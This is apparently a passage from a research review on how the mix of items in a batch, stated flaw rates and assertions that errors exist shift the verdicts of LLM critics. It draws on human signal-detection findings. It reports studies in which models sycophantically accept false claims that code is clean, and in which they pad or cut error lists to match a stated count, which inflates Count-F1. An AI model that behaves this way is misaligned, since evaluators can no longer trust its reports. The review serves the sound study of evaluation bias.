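Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7–23% of decisions on harm and marking. Replacing the texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%, so both verdicts and texts affect the decisions. Replacing both changed 9–22%, less than the sum of the separate effects, so their effects overlap. Part of the effect may come from the mismatch created by the edits, since a model would not normally see one batch's texts next to another batch's verdicts.

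Two further results bear on the experienced share. Lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level changed 8–54% of decisions, while shuffling them among the neighbours changed 5–19%. This suggests that the overall level of the earlier verdicts matters, and not just which neighbour received which. Reordering the neighbours changed 4% of decisions on the first item in a batch, which the model judges before it has written any verdict, compared with 10–12% in the other slots tested.

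None of this shows which way a critic's verdicts move when flaws become more common, because the researchers filled the batches at random. If half of all items are positive, about three in four random batches of 25 contain 10 to 15 positive items, so the share of positive items varies little between batches. The paper also describes an earlier experiment that placed 144 borderline comments among either benign or harmful neighbours. It reports that the neighbours affected the verdicts, but not in which direction.

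### Experiments that change the mix

An older experiment measured whether earlier items in a batch raise or lower a model's ratings of later ones. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four language models to rate how relevant text passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with four or eight passages whose correct rating was 2. The four or eight passages before them were either all irrelevant (0) or all highly relevant (3), and the final passages were the same in both conditions.

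GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave the final passages lower scores after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. The researchers call this threshold priming, since the earlier passages seem to set the standard for the later ones. It is a contrast effect, in which a judgment moves away from the surrounding items. A critic that behaved this way would be more lenient towards a borderline paper after reading several badly flawed ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less consistent, showing the effect with four earlier and four later passages, no reliable difference with four earlier and eight later, and a slight reversal with eight of each. All four models are several generations old, and the experiment used only the two extreme mixes of earlier passages.

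*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) covered a wider range of mixes. The share of studies that actually met the inclusion criteria ranged from 2.9% to 53% across five published software engineering reviews. Two models decided which studies to include, judging each study both alone and in random batches of 20. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each model's inclusion rate was in batches than alone.

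| Studies that truly belonged | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Batching made Llama include more studies when few belonged and far fewer when about half did. Hida and colleagues suggest that Llama may pull the share of studies it includes from each batch towards some intermediate value. That would cause many false alarms when few studies belong. When 2.9% of studies belong, more than half of random batches of 20 contain none that do, so including any study from such a batch is a mistake. In the review where 3.5% belonged, batching moved 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of these moves were correct.

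The evidence that the mix caused these shifts is fairly weak. The five reviews also differ in topic and inclusion criteria, only one was close to balanced, and the researchers ran each condition once. GPT-5-mini's results barely changed in three of the five reviews. A stronger test would keep the judged studies the same and change only the items shown with them, as the relevance experiment did.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. The models answered either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers about similar items. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were also accurate, so a mostly-"no" history in code review meant that most of the earlier code was bad. The share of flawed items and the share of negative verdicts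 therefore varied together.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a critique task, and code review was the most affected of the three subjects. A history of earlier turns changed the model's most common answer in 29% of the code-review comparisons, compared with 15% overall. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where a model's answers already varied quite a bit without a history as on items where it always gave the same answer. Fifty earlier turns had about the same average effect as five, so a short history may be enough to influence a critic.

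The paper is much less clear about which way the models move. Temkit concludes that most move towards the majority of the earlier answers, but this conflicts with the paper's definition of its score, in which a positive value means a move towards the majority. The average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113, which would make "no" 11 percentage points less likely. A follow-up on code review with two small models supports this reading, since mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both raised the probability of "yes" from its starting level of 13–14%.

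The two readings give opposite results. If the definition is right, "no" was about 6 points less likely after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one, which is a contrast effect. If the written conclusion is right, "no" was about 17 points more likely. The experiment is good evidence that earlier judgments affect later ones, but it doesn't show whether a critic flags more or less after seeing many flaws.

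It also shows why comparing against an empty conversation isn't enough to isolate the effect of the mix of flawed and sound items. Evenly split histories moved the average score almost as far as mostly-"no" ones (−0.101 against −0.113), so much of the shift came from having a history of judgments at all. Length alone doesn't explain this, because in two models that Temkit tested on code review, fifty general-knowledge questions shifted the answers much less than fifty balanced judgments did. An experimenter has to compare histories of the same length and kind that contain different shares of flawed items.

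Worked examples seem to have the opposite effect to threshold priming. Temkit cites Zhao and colleagues (2021), who found that language models favour the label that is most common among the examples in their prompt (majority-label bias), as well as the labels of the most recent examples. Later studies found that these biases persist across model sizes, although a very large number of examples can overcome some of them. If critics share majority-label bias, a prompt with three flawed examples and one sound one will make them more likely to flag flaws, and reversing the proportions will make them less likely to do so.

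### How people respond when targets become rare

Psychologists have studied this question in people for much longer and have also found shifts in both directions. The better-known finding is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that later studies found the effect in other searches, including for road hazards and for cancers on mammograms.

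The extra misses come mostly from a stricter criterion. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) replicated the effect with a search for tools among other objects. When the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31% and false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 3.7 in both cases, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.6 to 1.4.

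*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made the criterion much stricter and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Larger drops in prevalence came with larger shifts in criterion. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

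The opposite finding is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of what counts as a target when targets become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a series of dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

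Feedback explains much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge dots like these with and without feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. The share of blue dots dropped without warning from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. In both cases d′ stayed about the same, so the change was again mainly in the criterion.

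Lyu and colleagues suggest that what observers monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people may notice only that they are saying "blue" less often. If they don't realise that blue dots have become rare, they may conclude that they have been too strict and start to accept more doubtful cases. With feedback, they can see their errors. When few dots are blue, most errors are false alarms, so people become stricter to avoid them.

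Withholding feedback doesn't always widen the concept. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, the widening disappeared among people who had done the version with feedback first. They may have learned from the feedback that targets were rare and kept that expectation. Caruso and colleagues note that in recent search tasks, such as spotting road hazards, removing feedback eliminated the stricter criterion without producing a reliably looser one. The widening may be more typical when people classify single items along a continuum than when they search for a target among other things. Critique has elements of both, because the critic has to find a possible flaw and then decide whether it is serious enough to count.

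Some causes of the human effects may not apply to language models. When Fleck and Mitroff let observers correct their previous answer, misses at 2% prevalence fell to 10%, and prevalence no longer had a statistically reliable effect. Many of the misses had been hasty key presses by people who had noticed the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. A model that writes a verdict on each item has no obvious equivalent of pressing the wrong key out of habit, though it could still learn from the context that one answer is usually right.

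### Two opposite predictions for a critic

A critic that followed the low-prevalence pattern would flag less readily when flaws were rare and more readily when they were common. Under the concept-change pattern, it would do the reverse. Suppose the critic from the earlier worked example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, sees a batch full of flawed items and its criterion shifts by 0.3. If it becomes readier to flag, its hit rate rises to 94% and its false-alarm rate to 29%. If it becomes more reluctant, the rates fall to 84% and 13%. An experimenter who corrected for the wrong shift would make the distortion worse.

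Feedback may explain why the results from language models differ. A critic working through an unlabelled batch has its own verdicts but gets no feedback on whether they were right, like the people who widened their concept. Llama's behaviour in the screening experiment fits this comparison, since it included more studies when few belonged. Labelled examples, by contrast, show the critic how common flaws are, much as feedback does for people, and majority-label bias should then lead it to flag more items when flaws are common.

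This is only a conjecture. None of these experiments gave a model the same items with and without feedback. The explanation of the human effect relies on people noticing how often they say "yes" and adjusting for it, and it isn't clear that language models do anything similar. The reversal in the larger Llama 2 suggests that the direction of the effect may depend on the model and the length of the batch.

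A direct test would place the same flawed and flawless items among other items, with, say, 20% or 80% of those others flawed. It would keep the test items in the same positions and count both hits and false alarms. Comparing runs with and without labels on the other items would show whether feedback matters for models as it does for people.

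## When the prompt states how common flaws are

Some prompts state how common errors are, for instance that about 20% of the papers contain one. A critic that reviews one paper per call may have no other information about prevalence in the test set. Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much the figure should change the judgments of a critic that treats it as accurate.

### What an ideal observer would do

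The odds of a flaw are the probability that an item is flawed divided by the probability that it is sound, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading the item:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the item. It is the number of times more likely that evidence would be if the item were flawed than if it were sound. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

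log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + log of the likelihood ratio

The stated share affects only the first term on the right. If it changes from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of every item rise by the same amount:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

Log-odds are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and adding 2.77 nats multiplies them by 16. The evidence term stays the same, so d′ does too.

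Changing the stated share of flawed items shifts the log-odds of every item but leaves many verdicts unchanged. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an ideal observer flags an item when the odds of a flaw are better than even. That requires a likelihood ratio above 4 if the stated share is 20%, but only above 1/4 if it is 80%. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% therefore changes the verdict only for items with ratios between those two values, so it should matter for doubtful flaws and make no difference to blatant ones.

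The critic in the earlier worked example has a d′ of 2.12, and its best criterion is minus the prior log-odds divided by d′. When the stated share of flawed items rises from 20% to 80%, this criterion falls from 0.65 to −0.65, the hit rate rises from 66% to 96%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 34%. This shift is the correct response to the stated share, and it gives the fewest errors if that share is true. A large change in hit rate therefore doesn't show that a critic is misusing the figure, but it does mean that hit rates can't be compared between studies that state different shares.

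### How language models respond

Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, with this benchmark. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The three sets of texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study as 20%, 50% or 80%. Laubrock calculated the log-odds from the probabilities the models gave to "AI" and "human" as the next word, instead of having them write an answer.

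The table shows how many nats the log-odds of "AI" rose, on average, when the stated share of AI texts went from 20% to 80%. For an ideal observer, they would rise by 2.77 nats. Laubrock also tested three of the model families with a version of the sentence that gave the human share first.

| Model | Base, AI share first | Post-trained, AI share first | Base, human share first | Post-trained, human share first |
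|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 | 0.16 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 | – | – |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 | 1.35 | 4.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.07 | 1.48 |

Every base model moved in the right direction, but only by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the sentence multiplied the odds of "AI" by about 42,000, while an ideal observer would have multiplied them by 16. OLMo 3 Think, which its developers trained for explicit reasoning, hardly changed with post-training.

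The two wordings state the same fact, so an ideal observer would respond the same way to both. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B's response shifted about half as much when the human share came first, so it evidently depended on the phrasing as well as the number.

The shift was also nearly the same for every text in the base models, as it should be, but it varied a good deal between texts in the post-trained models. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model may treat the sentence less as background information to combine with the evidence and more as a cue about which answer the questioner expects.

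### Criterion and discrimination

Signal detection theory predicts that stating how common flaws are will move the criterion but not change d′. The results roughly matched this prediction. Across 72 comparisons, one for each combination of model version, set of texts and order of the answer options, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but 28 of the 72 were statistically reliable, so they weren't all noise.

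In 24 of the comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer, whatever share of flawed texts the prompt stated. An unchanged criterion can hide a large response to the prompt. Post-training raised Qwen3's shift in log-odds from 1.40 to 3.67 nats, but the shift in its criterion fell from 1.73 to 0.07, probably because the post-trained model already gave nearly every text the same answer. A researcher who counted only yes-or-no answers would have concluded that post-training made Qwen3 almost insensitive to the stated share. In Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, both shifts rose steeply.

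Even a sentence giving the share of flawed items as 50% moved the criterion by 0.42 on average, compared with no sentence at all. Adding such a sentence may not make a prompt neutral, because a model may otherwise respond as if the share were something other than 50%, or because any mention of a share may change its responses.

### Whether the post-trained models really overreacted

The main caveat, which Laubrock raises, is that post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Among texts of the same kind, their log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89 nats, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the base models. If post-training had only multiplied all log-odds by ten, the stated share would shift them by ten times as many nats, but no yes-or-no answer would change.

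For verdicts, the size of the shift relative to that spread is a more useful measure. This relative shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones. It still grew with post-training in five of the six families, but by much less than the shift in nats did. With the human share first, it grew in Gemma 3 4B (from 0.8 to 4.2) and stayed about the same in OLMo 2 (2.5 and 2.4).

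It is also hard to say what relative shift would be too large. In the standard model, an ideal observer's log-odds have a standard deviation of d′ nats among items of the same kind, so its relative shift is 2.77/d′. That is 1.3 for a critic with a d′ of 2.12 and 5.5 for one with a d′ of 0.5. A judge that can barely tell the items apart should rely heavily on the stated share, because it has little other evidence. Most of the models in this experiment were poor judges of authorship, and several ranked the texts the wrong way round. So "overreaction" is a fair description if the log-odds are meant as probabilities, but it is much less clear whether the models changed too many verdicts.

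### How one sentence can look like an effect of training

Suppose a developer compares a base model and its post-trained version as critics. Both have a d′ of 2.12. When the prompt doesn't state what share of items are flawed, both have a neutral criterion and catch 86% of flaws. The prompt is then changed to say that 80% of the items are flawed. Assume that the base model's criterion moves by a fifth of the ideal amount and the post-trained model's by twice the ideal amount, which is within the range of Laubrock's results in nats, and that the two models are otherwise on the same scale.

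| Stated share | Base: hits | Base: false alarms | Post-trained: hits | Post-trained: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 18% | 99% | 60% |
| 20% | 82% | 12% | 40% | 1% |

The two models are equally able in both rows. But post-training seems to have produced a critic that catches nearly everything when the prompt states a flaw rate of 80%, and to have ruined a good critic when it states 20%.

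It is unclear how far real critics behave like this. The models in the experiment were small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, and judging authorship is a different task from critiquing work. A critic that finds a sign error in a derivation has strong evidence, so the stated share of flawed work should have little influence on its verdict. The risk is greater for flaws that are a matter of degree, such as a weak control condition or an overstated conclusion.

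### Judges that keep to their own standard

There is also evidence that models can respond too little to information in the prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of whether a user's request was safe. In one experiment, they added a short explanation of slang or local terms in the request. The judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

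That figure is weak evidence that the judges are stubborn, because the explanations didn't change the correct answer. A judge that already understood the request had no reason to change its verdict. The explanations did improve the judges' scores on English requests that used terms from after July 2024, which the judges were less likely to know.

In the second, more telling experiment, Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe". One new policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content, and another banned even neutral questions about sensitive subjects. On the multilingual set, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the original policy from the prompt barely changed accuracy. The judges seem to have applied a standard they learned in training.

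The judges could follow new rules that didn't compete with that standard. They adapted more than twice as well when the prompt gave the same definitions but called the two categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety. Most also had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the ordinarily dangerous requests that the policy allowed.

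None of this work tested a stated share, so it is only indirect evidence against a strong effect. It also doesn't contradict Laubrock's results, because Alloula and colleagues counted changed verdicts, while Laubrock measured log-odds, which can shift a lot without changing the verdict. The tasks also differ, since safety training gives a model firm views about what is unsafe, whereas the authorship judges had little evidence to go on. A plausible guess is that a stated share will have little effect on a critic that already has a firm view of an item and a large effect on one that is unsure.

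### People who are told and people who learn

People treat a probability they are told differently from one they learn through experience. Hertwig and Erev reviewed this difference in research on decisions. In visual search, however, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes the findings on explicit information about prevalence as not yet conclusive.

*The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011) compared the two sources of information. Fifteen people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, in blocks of 300 images. Overall, 20%, 50% or 80% of the images in a block contained a weapon. Before each image, one of two symbols accurately indicated the chance that the next bag held a weapon. In the 20% block, for example, one symbol meant 50% and the other 6%. People received feedback after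 every answer.

After the 50% symbol, people searched empty bags for longer in the 80% block than in the 50% block, so the stated chance wasn't the only influence on their behavior. The symbols also affected search time. In the 20% block, people gave up sooner after the 6% symbol than after the 50% one, and in the 80% block they searched longer after the 94% symbol. The symbols had no reliable effect on misses. The false alarm rate in the 20% block was 2.4% after the 50% symbol and 1% after the 6% one, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

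Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that people build their estimate of prevalence over several dozen trials, and that explicit information can adjust this estimate but not replace it. They describe similar results from Lau and Huang (2010), who used coloured backgrounds as cues. The cues changed how long people searched when there was no target, but misses depended on the actual prevalence.

The finding about misses is less secure than the one about search times. Each person saw the 6% symbol before only about 12 bags that contained a weapon, too few to detect a modest change in the miss rate. The symbols also described prevalence imperfectly, because people had to learn what each one meant. On average, they estimated that the 6% symbol meant 13%. A later experiment with probability cues, reported in *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches* (Ishibashi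 and Kita, 2014), did find effects on misses and the decision criterion, as well as on search times.

An instruction given once, at the start, can have a larger effect. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) had students search for T shapes among about 24 similar shapes. Every display contained one or two targets. The researchers told one group of 45 students this, so the stated share of displays with a target was 100%. They told another group of 39 that there would be "0, 1, or 2 targets", wrongly implying that some displays had none. Neither group received feedback on accuracy after the 12 practice displays.

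| Displays with one hard-to-see target | "1 or 2 targets" | "0, 1, or 2 targets" |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 83% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Search time when the target was missed | 13.7 s | 9.4 s |

The low-expectation group found fewer targets and made fewer false alarms, which is consistent with a stricter criterion. Its members also stopped looking sooner. Only one of the 39 never gave up on a hard target before the 15-second limit, compared with 31 of the 45 people in the other group. The difference in hits lasted through all 297 displays. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who stop early find fewer targets and so see nothing to correct their belief that targets are often absent. One weakness is that they tested the two groups one after the other, in the same term, without assigning people at random.

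Feedback might explain why the instruction had a lasting effect here while the symbols did little in the luggage task. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lau and Huang gave no feedback either, and misses in their experiments still followed the actual prevalence. The students also had one instruction for the whole session, whereas the symbols and Lau and Huang's cues changed from trial to trial.

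A critic that judges one item per call is more like the students, since it sees no earlier items that could outweigh a false figure. In a long batch, a critic has both the stated figure and the earlier items, and the human results don't show which would affect its judgments more.

The students' shorter searches suggest that a low stated share might also make an AI critic stop sooner if it reasons at length, opens files or runs tests. It would then miss subtle flaws it had not reached, so stating the share would lower its d′ as well as shift its criterion. For a model that reads the whole item and answers at once, the stated share can change the verdict but not the length of the search. Neither Laubrock's experiment nor the study of safety judges tested whether critics stop sooner.

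## When the prompt says that an error exists, or how many there are

Some prompts use an error-asserting instruction, which tells the critic that the item contains an error. A neutral instruction asks whether there is a flaw and accepts "no" as an equally good answer. An ideal observer who fully believed the assertion would treat it as a statement that 100% of items are flawed and would flag every item, because no evidence in the text could outweigh certainty. Language models respond less uniformly. In the most direct experiment, telling the models only that errors exist changed their answers little, while stating a number almost completely determined the answers of four of the six models.

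### Existence and number in ErrorBench

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) tested both kinds of statement with a benchmark, ErrorBench. The texts came from CoNLL-2014, a grammar-correction competition whose annotators had marked the errors in essays by learners of English. Yang cut the essays into four-sentence passages with three to seven marked errors each, and kept the 123 that did not run across two essays.

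Six models checked every passage under five prompts. The neutral prompt was "Does this text have any grammatical errors? If yes, list them." The second said that the text contained errors and asked for all of them. The other three said that it contained exactly N, N + 2, or N − 2 errors, where N was the number the annotator had marked. The table shows how many more or fewer errors, on average, each model reported than the annotator marked.

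| Model | Neutral question | "Contains errors" | "Exactly N" | "Exactly N + 2" | "Exactly N − 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

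Telling the models that errors exist had a small effect. It reliably raised the count in only two models, by 0.62 errors in GPT-5.4 and 0.55 in Claude Haiku. GPT-4o's average rose more, by 0.90, but its response varied so much between passages that the rise could be due to chance. The other three models barely changed.

The stated number had a much larger effect. Switching between the two false counts, which differ by four, changed the number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported by 3.28 to 3.74. These models repeated the inflated number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers. The two Gemini models never repeated it, and their counts changed by only 0.21 and 0.14.

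When asked the neutral question, GPT-5.4 listed about 12 errors in a passage where the annotator had marked about five. When the prompt claimed two more errors than the annotator had marked, it listed only about seven. So a number in the prompt acts as a target, which can raise or lower the number of errors a critic reports.

The Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt, so their results don't show that they are better at resisting suggestion. In a later run that also asked for a corrected passage, they omitted it in 22 to 68 of 83 cases per prompt. Yang notes that the data can't show whether the models ignored the stated number of errors or generally report little. The 800-token limit on each answer may have contributed, if the models used some of those tokens for reasoning.

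### Why the count score rose

Yang's main concern is a score called Count-F1, which compares only the number of reported errors, R, with the number in the reference, N. It treats the smaller of the two as correct detections and the difference as mistakes, which works out to:

Count-F1 = 2 × min(R, N) / (R + N)

The score doesn't depend on which errors the model found. A program that ignored the passage and copied the number from the prompt would score a perfect 1 when the number was true. When the number was two too high, the program would average 0.82, the same as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored under that prompt. That is higher than five of the six models scored under the neutral question, and only Claude Haiku did better.

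An edit score checks the errors themselves. An edit is a specific change at a specific place, such as replacing "theirselves" with "themselves". Edit F0.5 combines the precision and recall of the model's edits, judged against the annotators', and gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × matched / (1.25 × matched + 0.25 × missed + unsupported)

Under edit F0.5, an unsupported edit counts four times as heavily as a missed one. Yang had the models write corrected versions of 83 passages, extracted the edits with the program ERRANT, and compared them with those of two annotators. Stating the true number of errors in the prompt, instead of asking the neutral question, raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average and edit F0.5 by 0.04. The two scores have different scales, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between the gains was statistically reliable in five of the six models.

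The two scores can move in opposite directions, as they did on one passage in which the annotator had marked four errors. Given a neutral prompt, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". Told that there were six errors, it reported "theirselves" again and added five more: four complaints about spaces before punctuation and one about an article before "depression". None of the five matched the other three marked errors. By the formulas above, Count-F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.80, while edit F0.5 falls from 0.63 to 0.18.

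Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been in the text the models received, since datasets of this kind often put spaces between words and punctuation. GPT-4o's answer quotes fragments such as "this ," with the space included, and Claude Haiku flagged spacing in another passage under the neutral question. The annotations still do not support the complaints, and GPT-4o did not report them until the prompt specified a number of errors.

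Yang also calculated an approximate edit score for all 123 passages from the models' one-line descriptions of each error. All six models scored highest when the prompt understated the number of errors by two, and Claude Sonnet's score doubled from 0.28 to 0.56. A critic that has to shorten its list seems to keep its better-founded complaints, which raises F0.5. The same false prompt lowered Count-F1 in five of the six models, even though it improved their edit scores.

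Telling a model the true number of errors can also help. It raised Claude Sonnet's approximate edit score from 0.28 to 0.51, probably because it stopped the model from listing about three errors too many. GPT-5.4's edit score stayed at 0.20 even though its Count-F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.99, so Count-F1 alone would wrongly suggest that it had become a nearly perfect proofreader.

### The missing flawless passages

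Every ErrorBench passage had at least three errors, so the experiment couldn't measure how often telling a model that errors exist makes it report errors in flawless text. The statement also gives no new information to a model that can already detect several mistakes in four sentences. The small effect of the second prompt is therefore weak evidence about passages where the mistakes are subtle or absent.

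Flawless controls would be easy to add, since the annotators' corrections already exist. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, gives its contributors a similar procedure, in which they fix the real error, submit the corrected sentence, and see whether the model still reports a mistake. Running the corrected passages through Yang's second prompt would show how a model responds when the prompt's claim about errors is false.

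Recent models do find fault with correct work. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests models on medical physics calculations, half of which are correct. When shown only the result of a calculation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms and GPT-6 Luna raised 18. In all 34 cases, the model also supplied a "corrected" value that was wrong.

### Statements that the work is sound

Conversely, telling a model there is nothing to find can suppress detection almost completely. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested how two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, rate code smells, which are signs of poor design, such as a method that is far too long. About 18% of the 700 code samples had the smell in question.

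Three prompts claimed that the code was clean. The false-premise prompt said that a static analysis tool had found no problems. The contradictory hint said that the code followed well-known design principles "without any doubt". In the third prompt, the user was completely confident that the code was clean and wanted confirmation. Under the false premise, the models found at most 4% of the smells in seven of the eight combinations of model and smell, and 18% in the other. The contradictory hint was less damaging, and the models found 0% to 58% of the smells. With the request for confirmation, they found 0% to 50%.

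Fahad and colleagues tested no prompt that falsely claimed a smell was present, so we can't tell from their experiment whether such a claim would cause a corresponding rise in false alarms. How much the claims lowered the hit rate is also hard to judge, because the results table has no row for the neutral prompt. The only baseline figure in the text, 50% for Llama on long methods, matches the table's figure for the confirmation prompt.

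The study reports a "false alignment rate" of up to 100%. This is supposedly the share of cases in which the model wrongly agreed with the prompt, but it evidently includes clean samples, where agreeing was correct. If only 18% of the samples had a smell, the model could have been wrong to say "none" in at most 18% of cases.

For the smell called feature envy, in which a method relies too much on another class's data, Qwen answered "none" to every sample under all three claims, which changed 73% of its answers. If the comparison is with the neutral prompt, Qwen had been reporting feature envy in 73% of samples, and so in about two-thirds of the clean ones. In that case, the false claims removed many false alarms along with all of its hits.

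### The same code labelled safe or vulnerable

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions and included sound controls. Eight models reviewed 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a security vulnerability and 435 matching pieces without one. The prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, then asked the model to decide for itself. The table shows the change in percentage points when the label went from SAFE to VULNERABLE.

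| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +28 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 |

In six models, the VULNERABLE label raised hits and false alarms by similar amounts, as a looser criterion would. In GPT 5.2, it lowered the hit rate by 9 points compared with no label, possibly because the model discounted an explicit accusation, while the SAFE label made almost no difference. The effect was also reversed in Mistral, but only with this wording. Mistral's hit rate was 22 points higher when the prompt said that the code had not passed its pre-merge checks than when it said that the code had passed them.

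The hit rate and the false-alarm rate shifted by nearly the same amount because the models could hardly tell vulnerable code from safe code in this test. Half the code was vulnerable, and precision stayed between 49% and 55% under every prompt, so hit rates were barely above false-alarm rates. When such a critic flags more code, both rates rise together. The shifts are therefore limited evidence about better critics. A label, like a stated share, should affect a critic less if it can find the flaws itself. The results within the experiment fit this, since the labels had less effect on flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, than on flaws that a reader can find only by reasoning through the program.

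### Asking a model to check

An instruction can also raise detection without saying that an error exists. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCBench, a benchmark built from 1,200 maths problems with an error planted in the question or in a partial solution. Some problems contradict themselves, for example by saying that 10% of a library's books are in German and later that 20% are. Fifteen models received each flawed problem twice, once as an ordinary question and once with an added instruction: "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering." The instruction also asked the model to report errors "if there are" any.

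On average, the models pointed out 26% of the flaws without the instruction and 66% with it. The smallest gain was 26 percentage points, for Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4% to 74%.

These gains are far larger than the effect of ErrorBench's statement that errors exist, but the baselines differ. Even ErrorBench's neutral prompt asked the model to look for errors, whereas PCBench's baseline asked it to solve a problem, and most models did just that. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that 13 models often failed to mention mistakes in a user's question when not asked to check. The PCBench result therefore measures the effect of asking for criticism at all, and doesn't estimate the effect of adding a claim that there is something to criticise to a prompt that already asks for criticism.

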